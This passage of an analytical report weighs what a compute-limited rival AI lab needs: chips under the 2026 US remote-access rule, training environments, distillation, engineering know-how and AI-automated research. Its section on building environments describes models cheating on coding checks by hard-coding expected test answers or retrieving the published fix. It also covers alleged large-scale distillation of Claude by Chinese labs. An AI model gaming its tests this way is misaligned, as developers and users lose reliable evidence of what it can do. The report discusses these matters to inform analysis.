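The one-third figure also conflicts with Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI, in which research compute outside the final runs was nine times the compute used for those runs. The two figures may define training differently, but a 27-fold disagreement shows how little outsiders know about research compute. The level of the ratio doesn't affect σ as long as the ratio stays constant, but nobody has shown that it did.

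The first estimate also falls to 1.49 for the years from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with a different calculation of compute prices. Whitfill and Wu describe all their checks as giving similar results, but by their definition a value below 1 means compute and researchers are complements. The statistical errors are large enough that the true value behind either figure could be on the other side of 1.

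Even if the second version is right, it is less discouraging for a small laboratory than it first appears. The relevant quantity is the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its own largest model. A laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute can run as many of these as the leader if its models use a tenth as much training compute. It runs short of compute for these experiments when it tries to match the leader's models. Newer work hasn't resolved the question, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* explicitly leaves out the conditions under which experiment or training compute would become the bottleneck.

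### The US limit on rented chips

A change in US policy now allows a more direct test. The United States had long restricted exports of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but many of those companies rented computing power in data centres abroad. In November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule restricting these rentals, effective 19 November.

According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers need a licence if they know that advanced chips are going to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The rule applies worldwide and also covers already installed chips if operators start using them this way. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance" (a measure of the chips' maximum speed),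 or roughly 750 H100s. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) reports that suppliers also need a licence if someone else uses the computing power to train models for those companies.

BIS decides on applications case by case, so the rule isn't a complete ban. VOA reports that some operators already providing such services have until 17 February 2027 to get permission. The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had advised that its export rules didn't cover the service of providing computing power, and had supported a bill to extend its authority.

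The threshold allows far more testing than training. The table shows how long 750 chips would take to do work discussed earlier, if each did as many useful operations per second as DeepSeek's chips did when training V3.

| Work | Operations | Time on 750 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments for the Transformer (2017) | 4.0 × 10^19 | 3 minutes |
| Experiments for MLA (2024) | 1.6 × 10^23 | 7 days |
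| Pre-training DeepSeek V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 5 months |
| Pre-training DeepSeek V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10^24 | 14 months |
| Training Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.7 years |

A laboratory limited to 750 chips could repeat the published experiments behind MLA in a week but would need more than a year to pre-train V4-Pro. The rule adds up computing power across data centres only if they are linked, so a laboratory could run separate experiments at several unlinked sites, each below the threshold, but it would need a licence to combine them for one large training run. Most laboratories also have chips inside China, so the table understates what they can do.

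### Delays so far, and delays that people expect

*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report carried by The Business Times in late November, described problems at Zhipu and Moonshot AI. Most of the details come from anonymous sources, and neither company responded to Reuters. Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but hadn't done so. One source said the new rule could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

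The November date was reportedly missed, but the slip into 2027 is still a forecast. The rule can't explain much of the November delay, because it took effect only on 19 November and gave existing services 90 days to obtain licences. The source blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation, which American companies had introduced at about the same time. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that those safeguards are likely to affect post-training, and therefore intermediate releases, in the near term. He expects limits on rented compute to matter more for the large pre-training runs behind flagship models.

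Moonshot rents computing power for training and prefers overseas providers. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. A person familiar with the company told Reuters that Moonshot expects the usual six months between major releases to stretch to 12 or more if it loses all overseas access, and that K4 could slip to around mid-2027. However, the rule still allows smaller services without a licence and larger ones with one.

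If each release takes a fixed number of chip-hours, a company has to lose half its compute for the interval between releases to double. Most of China's AI industry would lose less than that. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimates that remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's AI compute, according to Hindustan Times. Losing a quarter would stretch a six-month interval to eight months. Moonshot's forecast is therefore plausible for a company that relies heavily on rented compute, but it doesn't show what would happen to other laboratories.

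Martin Lau, Tencent's president, told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow and updates would come later. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips, so smaller laboratories may have a harder time. Moonshot has already abandoned a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre, The Information reported, and has looked for more computing power in Europe.

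Zhipu's latest release, by contrast, suggests that a better design can make up for some missing compute. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, a model built on an existing one with 750 billion parameters. Zhipu says that a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion. If that is true, the design let Zhipu match models roughly three to four times as large, just when chips were getting scarcer. But this is the company's own claim, and CAISI had found Zhipu's previous GLM-5.2 weaker on an unpublished test than its standard benchmark results suggested. The saving in training compute could also be smaller or larger than the saving in parameters, depending on how many parameters the model uses for each token and how much data it trained on. And Zhipu still designed GLM-5.5 with about three trillion parameters, so it wanted a larger model even with a more efficient design.

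How long the shortage lasts will depend on Chinese chips. The bank UBS estimates that domestic companies could supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. But market share is weak evidence that the chips are good enough to train a frontier model. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that 2027 will be critical to showing whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of leading Western developers. Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on such systems.

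Companies that build products on existing models have hardly noticed the restrictions. Jia Zijian, founder of the education company Inspired AI, explains in The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* that very few of these companies train their own models, and that those few don't need especially powerful chips.

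## Data, training environments and the outputs of stronger models

A laboratory with the right design and enough chips still needs data and training environments for its agent to learn from. Most training starts with text, which gives the model general knowledge but rarely shows each action in a long task. Developers therefore add recorded attempts and training environments. A recorded attempt contains a task, each action a model took and what the tools returned. A new model can learn to reproduce successful attempts step by step. In a training environment, the model makes its own attempts, and training reinforces those that score highly.

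A model can learn from one good recording of a task, whereas reinforcement learning needs many attempts at the same task, some better than others. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and environment companies for an Epoch AI newsletter. They quote a founder who said that trailing laboratories tend to prefer recordings. Recordings are easy to add to a training mix and avoid the difficulty of getting large-scale reinforcement learning to work.

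### Making one environment

Coding tasks often start from a repository, which stores a program's files and the history of changes to them. Suppose a library for handling dates crashed on 29 February until its programmers fixed the bug. A builder takes the version from just before the fix and packages it with an operating system and everything else the program needs, so that every attempt starts from the same state. The model gets tools for editing files and running commands, and an instruction to fix the crash.

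The checker is a set of automatic tests. Some failed before the programmers' fix and must pass after the model's. Others already passed and must keep passing, which catches repairs that break something else. An attempt scores 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. A clumsy repair that passes therefore scores the same as an elegant one, which is a problem for developers who want agents to write maintainable code.

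The builder then has to stop the model from cheating. The model might search for the published fix online or find it in the repository's later history, so the builder restricts internet access and deletes that history. It might also write code that recognises the dates in the tests and returns the expected answers, so the builder needs tests with dates the model can't see. The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named resistance to cheating as a key measure of quality, and one founder said achieving it takes "many many iterations".

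The task also has to be the right difficulty, because under GRPO a model needs a mix of successes and failures to learn from. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. If the model never succeeds, someone has to check whether the task is possible. If it succeeds about 70% of the time, a developer might replace the task with harder ones.

Hard tasks are expensive for a laboratory with few chips. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in G attempts is

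1 − (1 − p)^G.

If a model succeeds in 2% of its attempts at a task, the chance of at least one success is 73% with 64 attempts but only 28% with 16, the number DeepSeek used for R1. A laboratory with only enough compute for small groups of attempts would usually get no successful attempt to learn from on such a task.

### Prices and spending

Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, according to several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed, and a few very complex software tasks cost $20,000. A coding environment often holds a single task, while a copy of a spreadsheet program might hold hundreds. SemiAnalysis counted more than 35 companies selling environments. It put the price of a website replica at about $20,000 and reported that OpenAI had bought hundreds of them for its ChatGPT agent, which implies a total cost of several million dollars. A faithful copy of a complex product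 such as the messaging program Slack can cost around $300,000.

At those prices, 10,000 tasks would cost $2 million to $20 million, compared with the $5.6 million DeepSeek reported for V3's training run. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates that a developer also spends $480 on compute each time it trains on a task, assuming 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens at $15 per million tokens. Using a task five times would bring the total to $2,400, so a cheap, faulty task could waste more in compute than it saved in price. Mechanize builds environments and so has a reason to argue for expensive ones. With 16 attempts instead of 64, the $2,400 would fall to $600.

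The leaders spend far more. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on training environments in the following year. That is still small next to spending on compute. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on research and development compute in 2026.

Quality control is the main bottleneck, and money doesn't remove it. One founder said finding experts to write tasks isn't that hard, but managing them and checking their work is. Another interviewee complained that many website replicas are too buggy to use for training. But environments, unlike private training methods, are often for sale to more than one laboratory. Exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as shared ones, so a rival may be able to buy some of the same environments as the leaders.

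### What a design answer could replace

A design answer would be most useful before the rival builds or buys anything. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but don't improve other abilities as much. If a predictor could identify which kinds of task teach skills that carry over, a rival could skip the others. Suppose half the tasks it would otherwise buy with $10 million are useless. A reliable answer would double the number of useful tasks it gets for the same money and save the compute it would have used on the useless ones. The answer could also describe a good checker and list common ways of cheating.

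The rival would still have to build the repositories, replicas and tests, or pay someone else to. Coding agents can now write much of the code, so this work should get cheaper, but somebody still has to check the result. Some of the checking has to be done with the rival's own model, because a task that a leader's model solves 5% of the time might be impossible for a weaker one, and a new model may find ways to cheat that the previous one didn't.

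Some training material isn't for sale either. The coding company Cursor can make tasks from its users' data, and Anthropic has a partnership with Benchling, which makes software for biologists. A rival with few users and no such partners could have trouble getting realistic tasks, even if it knew which ones it wanted.

### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation offers a way around much of this work. For a prompt x and an answer from the stronger model, the teacher, made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the developer trains its own model, the student, to minimise

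loss = −Σ log p(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1}),

where p is the probability the student gives to the teacher's next token. The formula contains only the prompt and the answer, so the developer needs to know nothing about the teacher's architecture, its rewards or the environments it practised in.

DeepSeek showed how well this works by training several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on answers from R1. Epoch AI compares the results:

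| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME (mathematics) | MATH | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

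The largest student comes fairly close to R1. It does nearly as much arithmetic per token as R1 but has only about a twentieth of R1's 671 billion total parameters. The smallest student's score is most of R1's on MATH but little more than a third of R1's on AIME. Its 33.8% on GPQA is close to the 25% expected from guessing, since each question has four options.

Distillation needs little data. Epoch AI reports that around 4 billion tokens were enough to distill R1. At roughly six operations per parameter per token, training a 32-billion-parameter student on that much text once takes 7.7 × 10^20 operations, about 1/4,000 of what DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. If the chips ran as efficiently as DeepSeek's did, that would take about 630 chip-hours, or less than $1,300 at $2 an hour. The estimate leaves out the cost of generating R1's answers and of pre-training the student's base model, Qwen2.5,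 which Alibaba had already paid for.

How much compute distillation saves depends on the test. For the Qwen students, Epoch AI infers a saving of several times on GPQA and of multiple orders of magnitude on MATH, a difference it finds suspicious, so it also looked at broader sets of tests. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth as many training tokens. The speed of OpenAI's "mini" models suggests they may have several times fewer parameters than their teachers, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. Epoch AI tentatively infers from these results that distillation could reduce the compute a developer needs several-fold. The evidence is thin, since fewer tokens and fewer parameters are different kinds of saving and Olmo 3 had advantages besides distillation.

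Epoch AI thinks a distilled model a hundred times smaller than the model it learned from is unlikely to keep the same broad abilities. It also warns that distilled models may do well on the benchmarks their developers targeted and worse elsewhere. OpenAI's mini models, for example, often do worse on tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge.

The most important limit of distillation for agents is that it probably can't replace reinforcement learning. Epoch AI cites the post-training researcher Nathan Lambert, who argues that reasoning well across many environments typically requires large-scale trial and error. One likely reason is that recordings of a stronger model mostly show situations that its own actions led to. A weaker model makes different mistakes and has to practise recovering from them. A laboratory that distils a good starting model would therefore still need training environments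 and the compute to use them.

### What the American companies allege

American companies and officials say that Chinese developers have distilled American models on a huge scale. Anthropic reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) that three laboratories had generated over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models without permission. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek, and said the laboratories had targeted agentic reasoning, tool use and coding. MiniMax allegedly switched nearly half of its queries to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

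Epoch AI suggests that MiniMax may have got 100 billion tokens this way, 25 times as many as it took to distill R1. That is about 7,700 tokens per exchange. At the same average, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would total only 1.2 billion tokens, so the February count is weak evidence that DeepSeek depended on Claude.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reported much larger numbers. It accused seven Chinese laboratories and gave counts for five, which add up to about 190 million exchanges. The counts cover different periods, so the table also gives a daily average.

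| Developer | Exchanges alleged | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu AI | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Zhipu and Alibaba allegedly used Claude for more than collecting training examples. Anthropic says Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Zhipu also allegedly had Claude write tasks, supply solutions, set up tests and judge other models' answers. Alibaba allegedly used Claude to help build training environments and to research model architectures. If so, the two companies got from Claude some of the work that others buy from environment companies.

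Anthropic says it found in its own research that distillation can bring large gains with fewer exchanges than these, but it gives no figures. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's attributions, and it competes with the companies it accuses. OpenAI similarly says, according to VOA, that it stopped a campaign to obtain its models' hidden reasoning and traced part of the campaign to people with ties to Moonshot.

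The US government has backed the companies. In an April memo, White House official Michael Kratsios wrote that such campaigns let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems* quotes the memo as saying the models appear comparable "on select benchmarks", a qualification that fits Epoch AI's warning about narrow gains.

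On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory. MeriTalk reports that it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024. According to CyberScoop, the agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. The number of tokens extracted doesn't establish that, because it is small compared with the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek pre-trained V3. A few billion well-chosen tokens can matter a great deal in post-training, as the Qwen students show, but they can't replace pre-training.

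China's foreign ministry rejected the accusations and attributed the country's progress to "high-level scientific and technological self-reliance", Osmonbekov reports. In July, before Anthropic's September report, Moonshot told China's National Business Daily that the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from original changes to the architecture and that distillation did not explain them. This doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's later claim, because Moonshot could have collected millions of answers from Claude and still owe most of K3's improvement to its own design.

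### What it means if blocking outputs slows a rival

The best evidence that these outputs matter is that rivals reportedly slowed down when American companies made the outputs harder to get. The safeguards contributed to the delay of Zhipu's GLM-5.5 and also slowed Moonshot, according to an anonymous source in the Reuters report that The Business Times carried. The source said Moonshot had begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead. A chip shortage was also slowing Zhipu and Moonshot or threatening to, so the size of the safeguards' effect is unknown.

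If the reports are right, losing access to another company's outputs delayed Zhipu and Moonshot, even though both could read DeepSeek's papers and both say they have improved their own architectures. In that case, published ideas were not enough to keep them on schedule.

An answer about design could still have been useful to rival developers. A teacher model's outputs can make up for a lack of data, but also for a method that the student model's developer doesn't know. If Zhipu can't train a good agent because Anthropic has an unpublished technique, training on Claude's answers gives it some of the benefit of that technique, and a leaked description might give it more. The outputs may also just save time and money, in which case a laboratory without them could still build its own environments.

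Much of what the companies allegedly asked Claude to do was routine, labour-intensive work, such as writing tasks, solving them and grading answers, which suggests a shortage of good training material. This evidence is partial, because a laboratory can't expect Claude to reveal how Anthropic trained it. Zhipu and Moonshot may also have been short of methods, and used Claude for what it could provide.

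## Engineers and know-how

A rival with a sound design, enough chips and good data still has to turn them into a working model. Its engineers must keep thousands of chips running together for weeks, choose the many settings that the design leaves open, find bugs in software that seems to run normally, and judge ambiguous results. They can learn only part of this know-how from written instructions.

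### A bug that didn't stop the training

A bug mentioned in Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) is a good example. The company, which hosts open models and trains some of its own, was training a 3-billion-parameter language model. As jianyuh (2025) recounts in *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note*, the model was doing worse after a trillion tokens than its engineers expected. They had split each layer of the model across several chips. At the start of training, each chip fills its part of a layer with random numbers, which it generates from a number called a seed. The chips had all used the same seed, so parts of the model that should have started out different were identical.

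The engineers fixed the problem by adding each chip's number to the seed, but they had to restart the run. The lost trillion tokens had taken about 1.8 × 10^22 operations by the 6ND formula. That is roughly 15,000 chip-hours at the speed of DeepSeek's chips, or $30,000 at $2 an hour. A trillion tokens cost about $360,000 in a run like V3's.

The fix is a single line of code once someone has written it down, but noticing the problem took skill. Someone had to know how well such a model should perform after a trillion tokens, and trust that expectation enough to abandon the run.

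Hugging Face complains that published research makes training look straightforward because reports describe only what worked. A predictor trained mainly on such reports might predict failures less accurately than successes. But know-how can be made public. For example, Hugging Face has now described a bug that any laboratory can check for in its own software.

### Keeping a large run stable

Larger models bring other problems. While training V4, DeepSeek ran into loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in a model's prediction error. *DeepSeek-V4* describes two remedies. The first changes how the router, the part of a mixture-of-experts model that chooses experts for each token, is updated. The router and the rest of the model normally update in step, but DeepSeek found that training was more stable when it decoupled them. When its software detects a spike, it returns the model to a slightly earlier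 state, trains with decoupled updates for a while and then goes back to normal. The second remedy keeps one set of numbers inside each layer between −10 and 10 and caps another at 10.

DeepSeek reports that the limit worked in its own training runs. A rival can copy both remedies, but a new design may become unstable in ways nobody has described yet.

Published instructions are more useful to builders who start from an existing model. In *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), researchers continued training DeepSeek's V4-Flash on 128 of Huawei's Ascend chips, using Huawei's training software. The run completed all 800 steps without skipping any. But it covered at most 840 million tokens, compared with 32 trillion in V4-Flash's pre-training, so it is weak evidence of how hard it is to train a large model from scratch.

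*SLAI T-Rex* also points out that benchmark differences are hard to interpret if training is unstable. A rival that tests a new design against its old one might therefore reject the better design because of a bad training run.

Some practitioners think this skill is very hard to steal. In *What It Takes to Compete in AI with the Latent Space Podcast* (Schneider and Hauser, 2024), Jordan Schneider asked what a state would still lack if it stole GPT-4's weights and read OpenAI's emails for months. Shawn Wang, a host of Latent Space, said it would lack hard-won expertise in managing large clusters, some of it specific to the data centre Microsoft had built for OpenAI. His co-host, Alessio Fanelli, compared the problem to the Soviet chip industry, saying that those who copy a product can reproduce much of it but not the process behind it, and soon fall behind again.

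Fanelli also expected open-source developers to find it hard to build a better model than GPT-4. Four months after the interview appeared, DeepSeek released V3 and judged it comparable to the newer GPT-4o. The need for know-how had evidently not stopped a laboratory with strong engineers of its own from competing.

### Meta and xAI

Companies with plenty of chips are useful to compare because a shortage of compute can't explain their failures. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it had money, chips and years of experience with language models. Llama 4 used a mixture of experts, as DeepSeek's V3 had, but many developers found it disappointing. Meta then spent much of 2025 hiring researchers from its competitors, some on enormous pay packages. On 7 April 2026, Epoch AI wrote that the results of this hiring remained to be seen. A day later, Meta released Muse Spark, its first model under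 its new AI chief, Alexandr Wang.

Even if Muse Spark is a much better model than Llama 4, the new staff are not the only reason. Ho and colleagues' estimate implies that methods across the field improved about sixfold in the year between the two models. Meta had also added computing power and had more time to learn from published work on reasoning models. It reorganised its AI teams, and Epoch AI mentions reports that it discussed dropping Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, in favour of a closed one. Bad luck may also partly explain Llama 4's results, since Mertens and colleagues found that efficiency varied widely even between models from the same developer in the same period.

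The case shows that chips and published methods don't guarantee a good model, but it can't tell us how much of the difference came from people.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, started in 2023, years after OpenAI and Anthropic. By February 2025, its Grok 3 was close to the leading models. xAI had hired experienced researchers from established laboratories and had built one of the world's largest AI clusters within months. Most of the basic ideas were already public. A new company could therefore buy enough know-how to reach the frontier in about two years, provided it could also buy the chips.

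xAI probably used its chips less efficiently than other developers. Epoch AI thinks Grok 3 and Grok 4 were inefficient for their size, and Rohin Shah also picked out Grok 3 as inefficient when he criticised Scher's estimates. If they are right, xAI used compute to make up for weaker methods or less practised engineers. A compute-poor laboratory can't do that.

### What companies pay for

Companies pay well for these skills. According to Epoch AI, junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, while junior researchers at DeepSeek earn the equivalent of $100,000 to $200,000. Even after adjusting for the cost of living, the American companies pay about twice as much. They can also offer more chips, which Fanelli saw as a major attraction for good researchers. A laboratory with little compute may therefore find it harder to hire people who could help it use that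 compute well.

Pay can give a rough idea of how much staff add to research. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company divides its budget as well as possible, then

share of spending on an input = % rise in research effort from 1% more of that input.

The reasoning is that a company would shift money between chips and staff until the last dollar spent on each bought the same improvement. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If that share stays the same, doubling the staff multiplies research effort by 2^(1/3), or about 1.26, while doubling everything else, mostly compute, multiplies it by 2^(2/3), or about 1.59.

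These figures are illustrative. The real share for staff could be lower once a company counts all its experiment compute, and companies may misjudge what they need. A salary may also buy a competitor's ideas, in addition to skill, if the researcher used to work there.

### What researchers said in 2022

In 2023, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reported that AI researchers it surveyed in the United States named talent more often than compute as important to their projects. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) gives the details, based on 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones. Ninety per cent of respondents rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. If their budget doubled,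 52% would first hire researchers, programmers or engineers, while about a fifth would first buy compute.

Some 76% of the researchers had at least sometimes revised a project in the previous two years because they lacked compute, though 43% had never rejected one for that reason. Those who already used a lot of compute were more worried about having too little, and more likely to make compute their top budget priority.

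The survey dates from spring and summer 2022, before ChatGPT, and 67% of those who completed it worked in universities. It is therefore better evidence about ordinary AI research at the time than about rivals building frontier agents. Later evidence from large developers fits the worries of the survey's heavy compute users. DeepSeek attributed gaps in its model's knowledge to too little training compute, and OpenAI spent far more on experiments than on final training runs. Survey respondents also expected compute to matter less in future. While 59% strongly agreed that it had driven AI progress over the previous decade, only 40% strongly agreed that it would do so over the next.

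### How ideas fare once people test them

A written design can look better than it is. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each carried out one idea for a project on language models. Human experts wrote 19 of the ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the other 24. The researchers chose topics they knew, and the organisers then assigned each of them an idea at random without revealing whether a person or the system had written it. The researchers had three months, worked an average of 103 hours, and each produced working code and a short paper. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method.

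Another 58 experts then wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects, again without knowing where the ideas came from. Si and colleagues compared these scores with the ones reviewers had given the same ideas as written proposals.

| Average score, from 1 to 10 | Human ideas, on paper | Human ideas, after testing | AI ideas, on paper | AI ideas, after testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
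| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. After testing, the AI ideas scored lower than the human ones, but with only 43 projects that difference wasn't statistically significant.

Bad engineering doesn't explain the drop, since reviewers gave the two groups the same average score for code quality and nearly the same for faithfulness to the original idea. Scores fell mainly because reviewers with only the written idea had often assumed that a method would work, and the results showed that it barely beat a simpler approach, used too much compute or lacked a proper comparison. Six of the AI ideas had called for human judges, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. Leaving those six out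 didn't change the main finding.

In most cases, proposals' scores before testing were only weakly related to their scores afterward, which is the most worrying result for untested design advice. Even experts couldn't reliably tell which proposals would turn out well. A rival that gets a plausible design from an ordinary chatbot would therefore have to test it before relying on it.

A good predictor of which designs work might do better. Si and colleagues suggest training models to forecast an idea's effectiveness from the results of past research, but the rival would need some reason to trust the forecast. The study is also limited to new ways of prompting language models, and the system that wrote the AI ideas is now old, so its scores are weak evidence of how good a current system's ideas would be.

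### Whether AI can do the engineering

If AI systems can write the code, debug it and run the experiments, a rival needs fewer experienced engineers. This seems to be happening already at Anthropic, by its own figures. *RSI Is the New AGI* cites the company as saying that Claude writes 80% of its code, up from less than 5% before the preview of its coding tool, Claude Code. Code output per person has risen eightfold. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind those percentages.

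More code doesn't bring proportionally more progress, since much of the code may be routine or unnecessary. Staff surveyed by Anthropic estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely an overestimate. In a survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, technical workers reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is optimistic about automating more of AI research. He argues in *Automating AI Research* (2026) that many of the tasks involved would take a person a few hours, and that AI systems can increasingly do tasks of that length. But somebody still has to choose the tasks and decide what the results mean.

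In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested that part directly. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on Claude, separate credits for chips, and internet access. The researchers who wrote those papers helped word the questions without hinting at promising approaches, and later graded the results.

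The agents did all the engineering. They repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and checks, and produced complete papers. People stepped in to fix a bug in the agents' harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Nine of 11 collaborators surveyed in advance had expected the agents to do worse, predicting that they would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

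The research was much worse. On a scale from 1 to 6, the original authors gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections. Yet the agents had started with ideas similar to the authors'. They dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours, after small tests that couldn't have shown whether they would work. One agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but committed to an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised the research, the agents added caveats instead of changing course, and they finished with more than half their Claude budget unspent.

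The study is limited because it covers only two questions, and the graders, who had already answered the same questions in their own way, knew that an AI had written the papers. However, a repeat on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software led to similar failures. Kirgis and colleagues plan to try newer models. They also don't know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research rather than on improving a score that a computer can check. Agents have already beaten human experts at some tasks that are scored this way.

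For a rival with a leaked design answer, the agents' engineering skill may matter more than their poor judgement, because the rival would already know which approach to pursue. If it trusted the answer, it could tell the agents not to give up after one weak result. Each agent in the study used about $1,000 to $1,200 worth of Claude, not counting chips, while a junior researcher at $350,000 a year costs about $6,700 a week. But the agents' output was not good enough to publish, and nobody has tested whether a correct design answer would have fixed that. A large training run would also be harder to manage than the experiments in these papers.

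### What becomes scarce if engineering gets cheap

Cheaper engineering could also help AI improve itself. Better models would help researchers find better algorithms, which would lead to still better models. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would be strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips. In their model, it happens when

return to research × s × 6.5 > 1.

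The return to research is how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth in research effort, and it is estimated at about 1. The 6.5 comes from how scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise with compute. The remaining term, s, is how much research productivity rises for each extra point on that index. Given the other two values, s must be at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. If its staff became four times as productive in that period, productivity rose by a factor of 4^(1/16) per point, or about 9%. The fourfold figure is probably too high, and even so the gain per point is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation very rough and expect the gain per point to be rising.

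Two METR members write in a note (METR, 2026) that shortages of labour, data or compute could weaken the loop, but that the evidence for these bottlenecks isn't overwhelming and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026) that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth in their model if automation spreads across tasks fast enough. This result depends on assumptions about how quickly AI can take over the remaining work.

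A single laboratory is most likely to run short of compute for experiments. Suppose engineers spend six days writing and debugging the code for a test, which then takes four days to run on the chips. If agents make the engineering ten times as fast, the whole test takes 4.6 days instead of ten, and running it accounts for 87% of that time. Even if the engineering took no time, the test would still take four days. A laboratory whose chips are always busy would gain even less, because faster coding would only lengthen the queue of experiments.

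Coding agents also need chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. A laboratory that replaces engineers with agents running on its own chips has less compute left for experiments. It could instead rent agents from a leading company, if that company is willing.

Good judgement could become scarcer too. Agents can produce far more code and results than a few experienced researchers can check, and the two rejected papers show why checking is necessary. AI may take over this work as well. Cunningham and colleagues cite tests of research decisions in which Anthropic's Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. The tests are Anthropic's own, and choosing the next step well is easier than completing a whole project.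 If the improvement continues, however, a rival will need experienced people less, and its supply of chips will matter even more.

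## Agent software built around an existing model

A small group that works only on the harness, the software around an existing model, needs engineers and enough compute to run the agent, but no cluster or training data. An answer to a design question about the harness would therefore be easier to use than one about training. How much it could improve an agent depends on how much of the agent's ability comes from the harness rather than the model.

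### One step of the loop

Suppose an agent has to repair the date library that crashes on 29 February. Each step goes roughly like this:

1. The harness assembles a prompt from the instruction, a list of tools and some record of earlier steps.
2. The model writes its output, which includes a request to open a file.
3. The harness checks that the request is valid and permitted, then runs the tool.
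4. The tool returns the file or an error message, and the harness decides how much of it to show the model.
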